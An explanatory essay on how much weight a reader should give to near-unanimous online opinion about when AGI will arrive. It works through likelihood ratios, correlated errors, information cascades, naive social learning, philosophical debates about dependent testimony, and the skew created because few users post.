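# How much online agreement should count as evidence about AI timelines

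## What online agreement about AI timelines is, and what would make it evidence

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The most debated milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. Estimates run from "already here" to the next century. Much of the debate is public, in newsletters and on forums and social media. Research plans, career choices and government policy depend on these estimates, so many readers want to know what informed people think, and online posts look like a quick way to find out.

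Suppose a reader follows a few hundred accounts that write about AI, and nearly all of them expect AGI within two or three years. From her own reading alone, she would have put the chance of that at about 20%. Should she raise it to 25%, 50% or 90%?

Her situation is common enough to have a name. Eric Schmidt, the former Google CEO, calls the belief that AI will soon start improving itself and race ahead the "San Francisco Consensus." On a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, he explained the name by saying that "everyone in San Francisco believes this — everyone I know, anyway." On another occasion, when he put AGI three to five years away, he said the reason was that "everyone who believes this is in San Francisco," according to Music Business Worldwide's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt*. The first remark is about what people in one city think, while the second is about where the believers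 live, which ought to make a listener wonder who is missing from the sample.

Some feeds are one-sided in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, begins by observing that the usual complaint about AI is that it is overhyped. A reader who mostly follows people with that complaint sees an equally lopsided feed and has the same problem.

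### A timeline is a spread of probability

People post years. What a careful forecaster has in mind is a probability for each year, including some probability that the milestone comes very late or never. Here is an invented forecaster:

| Year | Chance AGI arrives in that year | Chance it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 11% | 33% |
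| 2030 | 9% | 42% |
| 2031 | 7% | 49% |
| 2032 | 6% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | |

This forecaster's single most likely year for AGI, the mode, is 2028, but they think there is a 78% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of that year. Their median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2032. Someone who posts "AGI 2028" could mean their mode, their median, or a year they merely won't rule out.

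Some newspapers have overstated how much forecasters changed their minds by comparing a mode with a median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might run out of control. The year in the title was the group's most likely one, or mode. When the group released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, several papers, including *The Guardian*, compared that year with new median figures and treated the whole gap as a change of mind, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The forecasters' medians for AGI had moved by less. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member, went from 2028 to the end of 2030, and his colleague Eli Lifland went from 2031 to the start of 2035.

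### A date needs its definition

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) sets this claim beside the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Brockman did not rely heavily on this definition. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" in remarks that *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes from another reporter.

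Five weeks later the investor Nathan Benaich published his annual *State of AI Report*, which included "AGI 2027" among its predictions for the next twelve months. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about whether that prediction can be scored, notes that it doesn't define AGI. Earlier in the year the Forecasting Research Institute had defined AGI before asking its standing panel of AI experts for a date. Its definition was a system on sale to customers that outdoes a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert's date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

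So within half a year, AGI was said to be already here, due in 2027 and due in 2050. Averaging these claims makes no sense, and they may not even conflict, since definitions of AGI vary. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google distinguishes generality from cleverness. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate, and he thinks the term referred to generality. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, doesn't call today's systems AGI because they must train on most of the internet to learn what they know.

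*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy institute RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists eight definitions in use. Some require AI to match a typical worker, and some the top expert in every field. Others require that AI automate AI research, or that it change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The charter's wording leaves open which tasks count and how many make up "most". The same label can also have different meanings. In one chapter, the review uses "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that beat people at every task, and in another for machines that do most professions as well as a typical person.

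Sarma and colleagues also separate three events that people date as if they were one: a capable system exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it; businesses use it widely; and its effects show up in productivity, jobs or national security. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do the work and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Different definitions do not explain all the disagreement, though, since the RAND team found that people in the same organization, with similar training and the same data, still reach very different timelines.

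Forty people who post "AGI by 2028" may hold forty different beliefs, so the reader with the one-sided feed has to say what their agreement would be evidence for before she can ask whether it is evidence.

### What people post, what they upvote and what they believe

Online agreement appears on platforms that work differently. X ranks posts largely by predicted engagement, so a reader sees a selection from accounts she follows and others she does not. On Reddit, a collection of topic forums, and Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, users vote items up the page. LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety discussion happens, and the EA Forum, its effective altruism counterpart, also rank by votes, but they give more weight to long-standing members' votes and let readers mark agreement with a comment separately from approval of it. A newsletter has one author, and its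 readers can unsubscribe.

"The community agrees" can refer to what people post, what they upvote or what they believe. Posts are the easiest to see and the easiest to misread, since someone who writes thirty times a month is counted thirty times and a member who only reads isn't counted. Votes include some of those quiet readers, but on most sites an upvote can mean "I agree", "well argued" or just "more people should see this". What members believe is what they would say if asked privately, which no feed shows. It can differ a good deal from posts and votes if people with one view are keener to post, or if those with the other view think it wiser to keep quiet. Even a perfect measure of private belief would only establish what members think, and whether that is evidence about AI is a separate question.

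### When agreement counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by this ratio gives its updated odds.

Suppose a reader fixes a definition of AGI and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is near, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then finds a report that is three times as likely to appear if AGI is near as if it is not. Her odds become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 possible worlds, AGI is near in 20 and far off in 80. If the report appears in 60% of the near worlds and 20% of the far ones, she would be reading it in 12 near worlds and 16 far ones, and 12 out of 28 is about 43%.

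A second report of the same strength, from someone with separate evidence, raises her odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, and a third such report raises her to 87%. Forty reposts of the first report leave her at 43%, and so do forty writers who each sensibly follow the ones before them, which economists call an information cascade. She can't tell from a feed which of these cases she is in.

She can treat the near-unanimous feed as one observation and ask how probable it would be if AGI were near and if it were far off. Suppose the accounts she follows would be nearly unanimous in 99 out of 100 worlds where AGI is near, and in 90 out of 100 where it is far off. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, and her 20% should rise to a little under 22%. If they would instead be nearly unanimous in 60 of the near worlds and only 20 of the far ones, the ratio is 3 and her estimate should rise to 43%. She sees the same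 feed in both cases, so how far she should update depends on what the same people would be posting if AGI were twenty years away. For any one-sided community, the test is whether its members would post something different if their view were wrong.

That test is odd because the arrival of AGI lies in the future, so nobody's posts can depend on it directly. They can depend only on present facts related to it, such as how capable current systems are, how fast they are improving, how much money is being invested, and what staff at the AI companies see before the public does. A feed carries information about timelines only to the extent that its writers respond to such facts. A first-hand account of an AI finishing or botching a week's work passes the test more easily than a post about how everyone in the office feels. The reader should also leave out any evidence she has already counted. If a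 new benchmark result has changed her estimate, ten excited reactions to it should not change it again.

Some forecasters openly treat agreement as evidence. *Updating my AI timelines*, an older forum post, gives several reasons for moving to earlier dates, including a quantitative model and the prospect of much larger training budgets. Another reason is that almost everyone else was moving the same way, which the writer still found persuasive after allowing for the bandwagon effect. The writer does not say how large that allowance was, though the strength of this evidence depends on it. The people who had not moved included those whose timelines were already short. Their agreement adds little to the case that the latest advances matter, because they expected AGI soon before those advances happened. People who changed their minds at least had a cause for doing so, though it may have been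 other people's posts.

Lifland's record shows how hard it is to do this consistently. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI and AI safety were selected for holding them. By mid-2024 his own median had moved from 2038 to 2035. In the AI Futures Project post, he writes that he forgets exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. They may have given him arguments he had not considered, which would be a good reason to move, or he may have just picked up their general mood. He does not say which, and may not be able to tell.

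### What to hold the feed up against

We can't observe what people would post if AGI were twenty years away. The next best thing is to compare what they do post with something that doesn't depend on those posts. We can use two measures of AI progress for this.

The first is the time horizon, from the evaluation organization METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper by METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues, defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI completes with 50% success. The researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI systems. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, which is how long the tasks take a person. The AI may be much quicker. Forecasters sometimes use an 80% success rate instead, which gives a shorter horizon for the same system, so any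 horizon has to be reported with its success rate. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the results by version and notes that some models are measured late or not at all.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is broader and combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from models that have taken several of them. This lets it compare models released years apart, even when the older tests have become too easy to distinguish new models. The scale has no natural unit, however, so a ten-point gain near the top may not be the same amount of progress as a ten-point gain lower down.

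The equivalent measure for people is their track record. Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Their record makes their opinions on AI worth having, even though it doesn't come from forecasting AI.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether feeds pass the test. Mathematical work addresses how informative a crowd's opinion is when its members copy each other or when only some of them speak. In experiments, researchers have let people see what others had chosen or hidden it from them. In surveys, members of AI communities report whose views they have adopted. The record of online mood since 2024 can be compared with time horizons and the Epoch index. Feeds can also be compared with structured surveys, which fix the respondents and the exact question in advance, and with forecasting platforms, where people enter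 dated probabilities and receive scores for them. Some forecasts about AI have now come due, so we can check who was right.

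## Theory: what agreement is worth when people copy one another

### If nobody copies

A one-sided feed gives the strongest evidence when its writers reached their views independently. Suppose each writer has some private evidence about whether AGI is near, and this evidence points the right way 60% of the time. A writer then says "near" 60% of the time if AGI is near and 40% of the time if it is far off. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so one writer saying "near" moves the reader who began at 20% only to 27%.

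Independent ratios multiply, though, so weak evidence adds up fast. Two agreeing writers give a ratio of 2.25 and ten give about 58, enough to take her from 20% to 94%. The writers don't have to be unanimous either. If 60 out of 100 independent writers say "near" and 40 say "far", the 40 "far" writers cancel out 40 of the "near" writers, and the remaining 20 give a ratio of about 3,300.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the voting version in 1785. His jury theorem says that if voters choose between two options independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of 3, 75% in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101.

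The theorem also implies that if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. On a question as hard as AI timelines, a reader can't assume that the typical writer is right more than half the time.

Writers are independent if, given whether AGI is in fact near, learning that one is mistaken doesn't change the probability that another has made the same mistake. Writers in social media feeds rarely come close to this.

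### Shared mistakes

People can make the same mistakes without copying each other. Two forecasters who have never met may extrapolate the same chart, use the same definition of AGI and overlook the same obstacle.

Say n people each estimate the year AGI will arrive, all with the same typical error, and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everybody makes the same one. If σ² is the variance of one person's error, the average of n independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/n. With correlated errors the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. To find how many independent people, m, would produce an average this good, set σ²/m equal to that expression and solve for m. The answer is the effective number of sources:

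m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 voices and r = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 100 voices count as about 3.3 independent people.

| Voices | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Upper limit (1/r) | none | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

However many voices there are, m never exceeds 1/r. Each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is their own, and r is the shared part's fraction of the variance. Averaging cancels the personal parts but not the shared part. If each person is typically off by ten years, the average of 100 independent people is typically off by one year. At r = 0.3, it is off by about five and a half years, and adding a million more people would barely improve it.

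If each of the hundred opinions would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 alone, their combined ratio is very roughly 3.7. That takes our reader from 20% to about 48%, a real update but far smaller than a hundred independent opinions would justify.

A reader can't observe r, the correlation between the forecasters' errors, because the errors are unknown until the true date is known. She can see how tightly the estimates cluster, but that can badly mislead her. If the typical error is still ten years but r rises to 0.9, the estimates differ from their average by only about three years. This looks like a well-informed consensus, but the average itself is typically off by nine and a half years.

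The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair's errors are equally correlated. No real crowd meets these assumptions, but the formula still shows how much more an independent opinion adds. A 101st member of the r = 0.3 crowd adds less than a thousandth of a source, while an equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to the crowd's adds a full source.

### A cascade, one person at a time

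Copying is a stronger form of dependence than a shared blind spot, and it can arise among people who are all being sensible. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) showed this independently. In both models, people choose one after another, each with some private evidence, and can see what earlier people chose but not why.

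A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose they post "near" or "far" about AGI. Each starts at even odds, has private evidence that is right 60% of the time, and posts whichever answer seems more likely, tossing a coin if the two seem equally likely.

Ann has only her own evidence, so she posts what it indicates, and everyone can read it off her post.

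If Ann posted "near" and Bob's evidence also points to "near", he posts "near". If his evidence points to "far", it exactly cancels hers, and he tosses a coin. So once Ann has posted "near", Bob also posts "near" with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% when AGI is near, and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% when it is far off. Multiplying these by the probability that Ann posts "near" (60% when AGI is near, 40% when it is far off) gives the first row of this table. The other rows work the same way.

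| Ann's and Bob's posts | If AGI is near | If AGI is far off |
|---|---|---|
| Both "near" | 48% | 28% |
| Both "far" | 28% | 48% |
| One of each | 24% | 24% |

Carol arrives next and sees two "near" posts, which together favor "near" by a ratio of 48/28, or about 1.7. If her own evidence points to "far", it favors "far" by 1.5. The posts slightly outweigh it, so she puts the chance that AGI is near at 53% and posts "near". She would have posted "near" with the opposite evidence too, so the next person learns nothing from her post. Dan, who comes after her, therefore faces the same choice and also posts "near", as does everyone after him. This is called an information cascade. Everyone in it reasons sensibly, but anyone who sees only the posts can't tell Carol at 53% from someone who is sure.

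If Ann and Bob disagree, their posts cancel and Carol is in the position Ann was in, so the process repeats until a pair agrees. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is less than one in a thousand. Each pair settles on the right answer 48% of the time and on the wrong one 28% of the time, so 48/(48 + 28), or 63%, of cascades are right. The other 37% stay wrong however many people join. People who ignored each other would each have been right 60% of the time, so copying raises accuracy by three percentage points.

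The reader can now work out how much evidence a feed of 100 identical "near" posts provides. The probability that Ann and Bob both post "near" is 48% if AGI is near and 28% if it is far off. The other 98 posts are then certain in either case, so the ratio for the whole feed is 1.7, against 1.5 for a single post. She should therefore move to 30%, compared with 27% after one post.

Better private evidence makes wrong cascades less common, but when each person's evidence is right 75% of the time, 19% of cascades are still wrong.

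Banerjee's example, which he credits to a referee, is starker. A hundred people choose between two restaurants that stand side by side. Before anyone gets a tip, A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine people then get private tips that favor B, but the one person whose tip favors A chooses first and goes there. The second person's tip cancels the first person's, so she falls back on the 51% and also picks A. Everyone else reasons the same way, and all hundred eat at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have gone to B and so would the rest. Banerjee calls the harm her choice does to those behind her a "herd externality". He notes that people who didn't yet know their place in line might all agree to hide the first few choices from one another.

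The problem gets worse when the first person to post is known to be better informed. Suppose Ann is known to be right 61% of the time and everyone else 60%. Bob no longer tosses a coin when his evidence conflicts with her post, because her post slightly outweighs it. He follows her, as does everyone after him, so the whole feed reflects only Ann's evidence. It is right 61% of the time, compared with 63% if Ann were no better informed than the rest. The review mentions that judges on the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, which stops junior judges from simply copying senior ones. On social media, by contrast, the best-known account usually starts the discussion.

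People who stubbornly follow their own evidence make a feed more informative than people who go along with others. If Bob were overconfident and always went with his own evidence, two "near" posts would carry a ratio of 2.25 instead of 1.7, and people who post later would choose better.

### Why the mood can turn on small news

A cascade can involve thousands of people, but it rests only on the evidence of the pair that began it. Suppose that after the hundredth "near" post, a public report points to "far" and is exactly as reliable as one person's private evidence. The ratio of 1.7 falls to 1.14. The next person's own evidence is now strong enough to decide what she posts. If the next two people both post "far", a new cascade starts in that direction. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that even a report slightly weaker than one person's private evidence can break a cascade.

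A crowd can reverse its behavior merely because people suspect that things have changed. In one of their examples, there is a 10% chance that the right answer is redrawn at random just before the 101st person chooses, and so a 5% chance that it actually changes. The crowd's behavior reverses a little over 9% of the time. People in a fast-moving field often have reason to suspect change, so opinion in a feed about AI could shift more often than the facts do. A sudden change of mood there is therefore weak evidence that something large has happened.

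Repeated public news eventually corrects the crowd. If each person's private evidence is right 75% of the time, 81% of cascades are right when there is no public news. An average of one public report per thousand people raises this to 86%, and ten per thousand raise it to 98%. AI has regular public tests, such as METR's time horizons, so in the long run opinion about its past progress should be more accurate than opinion on a subject without such tests.

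Agreement that rests on social pressure, by contrast, grows sturdier with each new member if dissenters are punished, and modest news won't shift it. A feed's reaction to news is therefore evidence of what holds its consensus together. If the consensus collapses after one middling result, it probably had little support. If it doesn't change, members may have strong evidence or strong reasons to keep quiet, and their posts alone won't show which.

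### What changes when people show numbers or reasons

Ann and Bob lost information because they could say only "near" or "far". Suppose they post probabilities instead. Ann's evidence points to "near", so she posts 60%. If Bob's also points to "near", he posts 69%, and if it points to "far", he posts 50%. Carol can now work out exactly what Bob saw, Bob doesn't need to flip a coin, and no cascade forms. If the line continues like this, each number reflects all the evidence so far, and the reader should adopt the latest number in the thread and ignore the rest. Averaging the numbers would count Ann's evidence repeatedly.

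This works only if people can make fine distinctions. The 2021 review has an example with three possible answers, say "far", "unsure" and "near", scored 0, ½ and 1. The penalty is the squared distance from the truth. Someone whose evidence is right 70% of the time faces an average penalty of 0.30 if she follows it and a certain 0.25 if she chooses "unsure", so she chooses "unsure". Her choice reveals nothing about her evidence, and everyone after her does the same. Having five options instead of three cuts the eventual error by more than half. But when evidence is right only 51% of the time, even 49 options are no better than three. A feed in which everyone agrees that nobody can know when AGI will arrive may be a cascade, just as one in which everyone expects it in 2028 may be.

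Sharing the evidence itself improves the outcome most. If everyone could see all the earlier private evidence, opinion would settle on the truth as the line grew. Smith and Sørensen (2000), as the review explains, showed that the same happens, more slowly, if there is no limit to how strong one person's private evidence can be. This is because every so often someone knows enough to contradict the whole line. But the learning can be so slow that an outside observer couldn't distinguish it from a cascade, where learning has stopped for good.

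A post that gives a probability for each year, with reasons, is therefore worth many posts that say "AGI soon". The difference matters most early in a discussion, while private evidence can still be lost.

### People who count the same source twice

The models so far assume that everyone knows exactly how much the others are copying. Real people keep track of this less accurately. In a 1974 model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their contacts' opinions, without asking where those opinions came from. Under mild conditions, everyone ends up agreeing. The final opinion is a weighted average of everyone's initial opinions, and each person's weight measures their influence.

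Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied when this crude process leads to the truth. They assumed that people start with independent estimates that are right on average, and showed that as the group grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks toward zero. This is more encouraging than the cascade result, because many networks meet the condition and their members don't need to be clever.

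Networks where one person has a large share of the contacts fail this condition. In the simplest version, where attention is mutual and people weigh all their contacts equally, a person's influence is their number of contacts divided by the sum of everybody's contacts. Suppose a hub has 100 contacts, who are also linked to each other in pairs. Those 100 people have two contacts each, so the total is 300 and the hub's first opinion makes up a third of the final consensus. The consensus of all 101 people is then worth fewer than nine independent opinions. The hub's share stays at a third as the network grows in the same pattern. On real platforms, attention is mostly one-way, which tends to favor the hub further. More generally, Golub and Jackson prove that the consensus can go wrong whenever some small fixed group gets at least a minimum share of everyone's attention, directly or through others,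 however large the network becomes. They also note that how quickly people reach agreement has nothing to do with whether they are right.

Their setup assumes that everyone starts with some evidence. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2019), in *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, consider this assumption a weakness of the DeGroot model. It probably overstates how well informed most online crowds are, because many of their members have no evidence about AI except what they read in the feed.

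Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, ask what a careful person should do in a network like this. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom all start from even odds that AGI is near. Ruth, a well-known forecaster, posts a 90% chance. Sam and Tom both read Ruth and take her number at face value, but they don't read each other. Each adds his own evidence and posts 70%.

Sam started from Ruth's odds of 9 to 1 and ended at 2.33 to 1, so his own evidence must have pointed the other way, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.26. The same is true of Tom. The correct combined odds are 9 × 0.26 × 0.26, or about 0.6 to 1, which is a probability of 38%, even though every post gives a probability above 50%. Someone who treats the posts as three separate opinions would instead multiply odds of 9, 2.33 and 2.33 to get 49 to 1, or 98%.

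Eyster and Rabin call this "anti-imitation". A reader has to subtract Ruth's post from Sam's and Tom's, because both already contain it. If Ruth had posted 70%, Sam and Tom would have added nothing, but if she had posted 55%, each would have added evidence for a higher probability. So the more confident the common source was, the less evidence its followers' confidence provides. Someone who sees forty accounts repeat a famous forecast should judge them by how far they depart from it.

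Hardly anyone does this calculation while scrolling, and skipping it has serious consequences. Eyster and Rabin describe doctors who can see which drugs their predecessors prescribed but not whether the patients recovered. Good drugs cure 20% of patients and bad ones 10%. In one version of the example, a rational doctor who has watched an initial colleague and 31 followers stick with a drug should still drop it after six of her own patients fail to recover, because she knows the followers were imitating. A naive doctor who sees 700 colleagues using it will consider it almost certainly good, even after hundreds of her own patients have died. They have in mind mercury, the leading treatment for syphilis for some four centuries. They concede that its net effect is hard to establish even now.

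Members of a naive crowd can become much surer than members of a cascade. In the worked cascade above, nobody ought to be more than 72% confident. Naive learners reinforce one another's confidence, and Eyster and Rabin prove that they can become completely sure of the wrong answer. Their paper *Rational and Naive Herding* finds that naive learners can be worse off on average than if they had never watched others. Near-certainty throughout a feed may therefore mean that its members have much better evidence than the people in these models, or that they are mistaking repetitions of their own opinions for new evidence. Experiments can test how closely real people resemble either model.

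### Does a follower's agreement count at all?

Philosophers have debated the same problem by asking whom a layperson should believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and wonders whether to side with the larger camp. His counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He suggests that adding followers should not make the guru more credible. He suggests the same is true of a small elite of opinion-makers with a large uncritical following, and of a rumor the novice hears from four people who all heard it in the same place.

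Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle that non-independent opinions add nothing. He maintains that Goldman's formal argument for this principle needs an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of the guru and the rumor are unconvincing.

Jennifer Lackey (2013) took the point further, arguing that a copier's agreement can still count as evidence. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out her argument before answering it, using the example of a logic exam. You can't solve a problem, so you look at three equally able classmates' answers. Two of them agree and the third differs, but you saw one of the two copy from the other. Most people feel that the copied answer adds nothing, so the evidence is evenly split. Lackey replies that it depends on how the copier copied. If he checked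 the answer first, his agreement is extra evidence, since an answer that a second person has checked is more likely to be right than one nobody has checked. Even if he only considered whether his neighbor was good at logic, his trust is some evidence that she is. A copier who would have copied anybody adds nothing, but Lackey thinks that is because he is being irrational and so no longer counts as his classmates' equal.

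Barnett grants much of this but still thinks dependence matters. In his counterexample, Dawn tells male chickens from female ones by how they move their heads, while millions of other people judge by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, nobody ever misapplies them, and nobody copies anybody. A chicken walks by, and Dawn says it is female while the millions say it is male. It would be absurd to be almost certain that the bird is male, because the millions all use the same method and will be right or wrong together. The two answers deserve equal confidence. Lackey's explanation doesn't apply here, because the millions are perfectly rational.

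For Barnett, the value of agreement depends on whether you could have predicted it in advance. If learning one person's opinion lets you predict another's with certainty, the two together are worth only as much as one. If you can only partly predict the second opinion, the two are partly dependent. A reader can easily apply this test to a feed by guessing, before she opens the app on the day of a big model release, what each account will post. The posts she guesses correctly are worth little, whichever side they are on, and the ones that surprise her deserve attention.

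The likelihood ratio settles a good part of this dispute, in Goldman's favor for disciples and in Lackey's for careful readers. A follower's agreement is evidence to the extent that he would have been less likely to agree if his source had been wrong. The guru's disciple agrees either way, so his ratio is 1. Bob, in the cascade, joined Ann 80% of the time when she was right and 70% when she was wrong, so his post added a ratio of 1.14 even though he was partly copying. Carol's post added nothing. A careful reader who accepts 80% of correct forecasts and only 50% of mistaken ones adds a ratio of 1.6, slightly more than a writer with independent evidence that is right 60% of the time.

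People who check a view before adopting it look the same online as people who copy it. Even Lifland isn't sure whether new arguments or the company he kept had shortened his timeline by 2024, and his readers know less about his reasons than he does. People who do check can also rely on the same check. If forty people trust a forecaster because he used to work at a leading lab, they have made only one check between them.

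Copying can help even when the people copied have no extra information. In an experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), participants had a public data set, and in one version they could also see what others had chosen. Those who saw the choices picked the best option more often, although the choices contained no new information. Presumably some people interpreted the data better than others. A reader who has seen the same charts as everyone in her feed may therefore still learn from how they interpret them.

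### When agreement is strong

Agreement is worth most when people reach it by separate routes. Five writers with independent evidence of the 60% kind have a combined likelihood ratio of 7.6, which would take our reader from 20% to 66%, while a cascade of a hundred took her to 30%. For AI, separate routes might be extrapolating METR's time horizons, studying the supply of chips and electricity, and tracking what companies manage to automate. Twenty people who all extrapolate the time horizons are close to Barnett's millions, who all use one method. A chip analyst who adjusts her assumptions until they match everyone else's date is no longer a separate source, even though her method differs.

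First-hand information counts for a lot because one strong signal outweighs many weak ones. Evidence that is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 9, more than the five writers combined. Someone who has spent a month giving an AI system real work and recording where it failed may have evidence this strong, and so may an employee who has used an unreleased model. But colleagues at one company have all seen the same model, so agreement among fifty of them is closer to one report than to fifty. Goldman also says a novice should look into an expert's interests, and employees who own shares in the company have an obvious financial interest.

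Readers can best deal with copying by checking the reasons themselves, because then they don't need to know who copied whom. The forum post *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives the example of a sprinkler that runs on some nights. Learning that it is night makes a slippery sidewalk more likely, unless you already know that the sprinkler is on. In the same way, once a reader can fully evaluate an argument for short timelines, it doesn't matter how famous its author is or how many people have reposted it.

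A reader can rarely evaluate an argument about AI progress fully, because it depends on technical claims that outsiders can't verify, which Goldman calls "esoteric" statements. He suggests an indirect check. If one side answers each piece of the other's evidence and the other side leaves its opponents' evidence unanswered, a novice has some reason to think the first side knows more, even without following the details. A feed full of agreement seldom allows this check because the objections appear elsewhere, so the reader has to look up the best critics of the prevailing view and see whether anyone in the feed has answered them. Goldman warns that quick, polished replies may show only that someone has practiced debating.

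## Theory and field data: what agreement is worth when only some views are shown

In the models of copying, everyone chooses in turn and every choice is visible. On real platforms, most people who follow AI never post about it, and those who do aren't a random sample. A feed can therefore be badly one-sided even if its writers are honest, well informed and independent of one another.

Suppose 10,000 people follow AI closely. Of these, 3,000 expect AGI soon, and one in ten of them posts about it. The other 7,000 don't expect it soon, and one in a hundred of them posts. That makes 300 "soon" posts and 70 "not soon" posts, so a reader who sees every post finds 81% agreement on a view that only 30% of the group holds.

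This is selective responding, in which people with some views post, reply or answer surveys more often than people with other views. Someone who thinks the world is about to change has something to write every week, whereas someone who expects nothing dramatic for twenty years has little to add after saying so once. Annoyance can also skew a feed toward skepticism. On a forum formed to mock AI hype, members who think the latest model is overrated have more reason to post than members who use it all day.

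The arithmetic is easier in odds. Among the 10,000 people, the odds of expecting AGI soon are 3 to 7. Those who expect it are ten times as likely to post, so the odds among posts are 30 to 7. This factor of ten is the posting ratio. It multiplies the odds as a likelihood ratio does, but it carries no information about AI because it reflects only how likely each group is to post.

### How few people do the posting

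Nobody appears to have measured the posting ratio for AI timelines, but researchers have found that posting in general is unequal enough to allow this kind of distortion. The Star's *Study* (2021) reported a Pew Research Center finding that 25% of American Twitter users wrote 97% of the tweets. Pew later found nearly the same on TikTok, where the top 25% of users made 98% of public videos and only about half posted at all, according to Axios' *Only half of TikTok users actually post on the platform, report finds* (2024). Political content comes from even fewer people. University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) attributes over 90% of it to 10% of users. In a Pew survey of X users, 74% saw at least some political content on the site and 14% posted some.

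The "funhouse mirror" image comes from the psychologists Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel. According to TechSpot's summary of their paper, they argue that social media amplifies extreme voices and mutes moderate ones, which gives users a warped idea of what most people think is normal.

Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, measured one such distortion. They asked Americans what share of active Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments over an 18-month period. The average guess was 38%, and the true figure was about 3%. Those accounts wrote 33% of everything on the site, and participants had guessed 38% for that too, so they were about right on volume but overestimated the number of accounts by a factor of 13. In a second study, participants could reliably identify toxic comments, but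 177 of 185 still overestimated the number of accounts posting them. People who spent more time on Reddit guessed no better. The researchers leave open whether people make the same mistake about harmless posts. If they do, a reader who sees forty posts expecting AGI by 2028 will think about forty people wrote them, when it may have been four.

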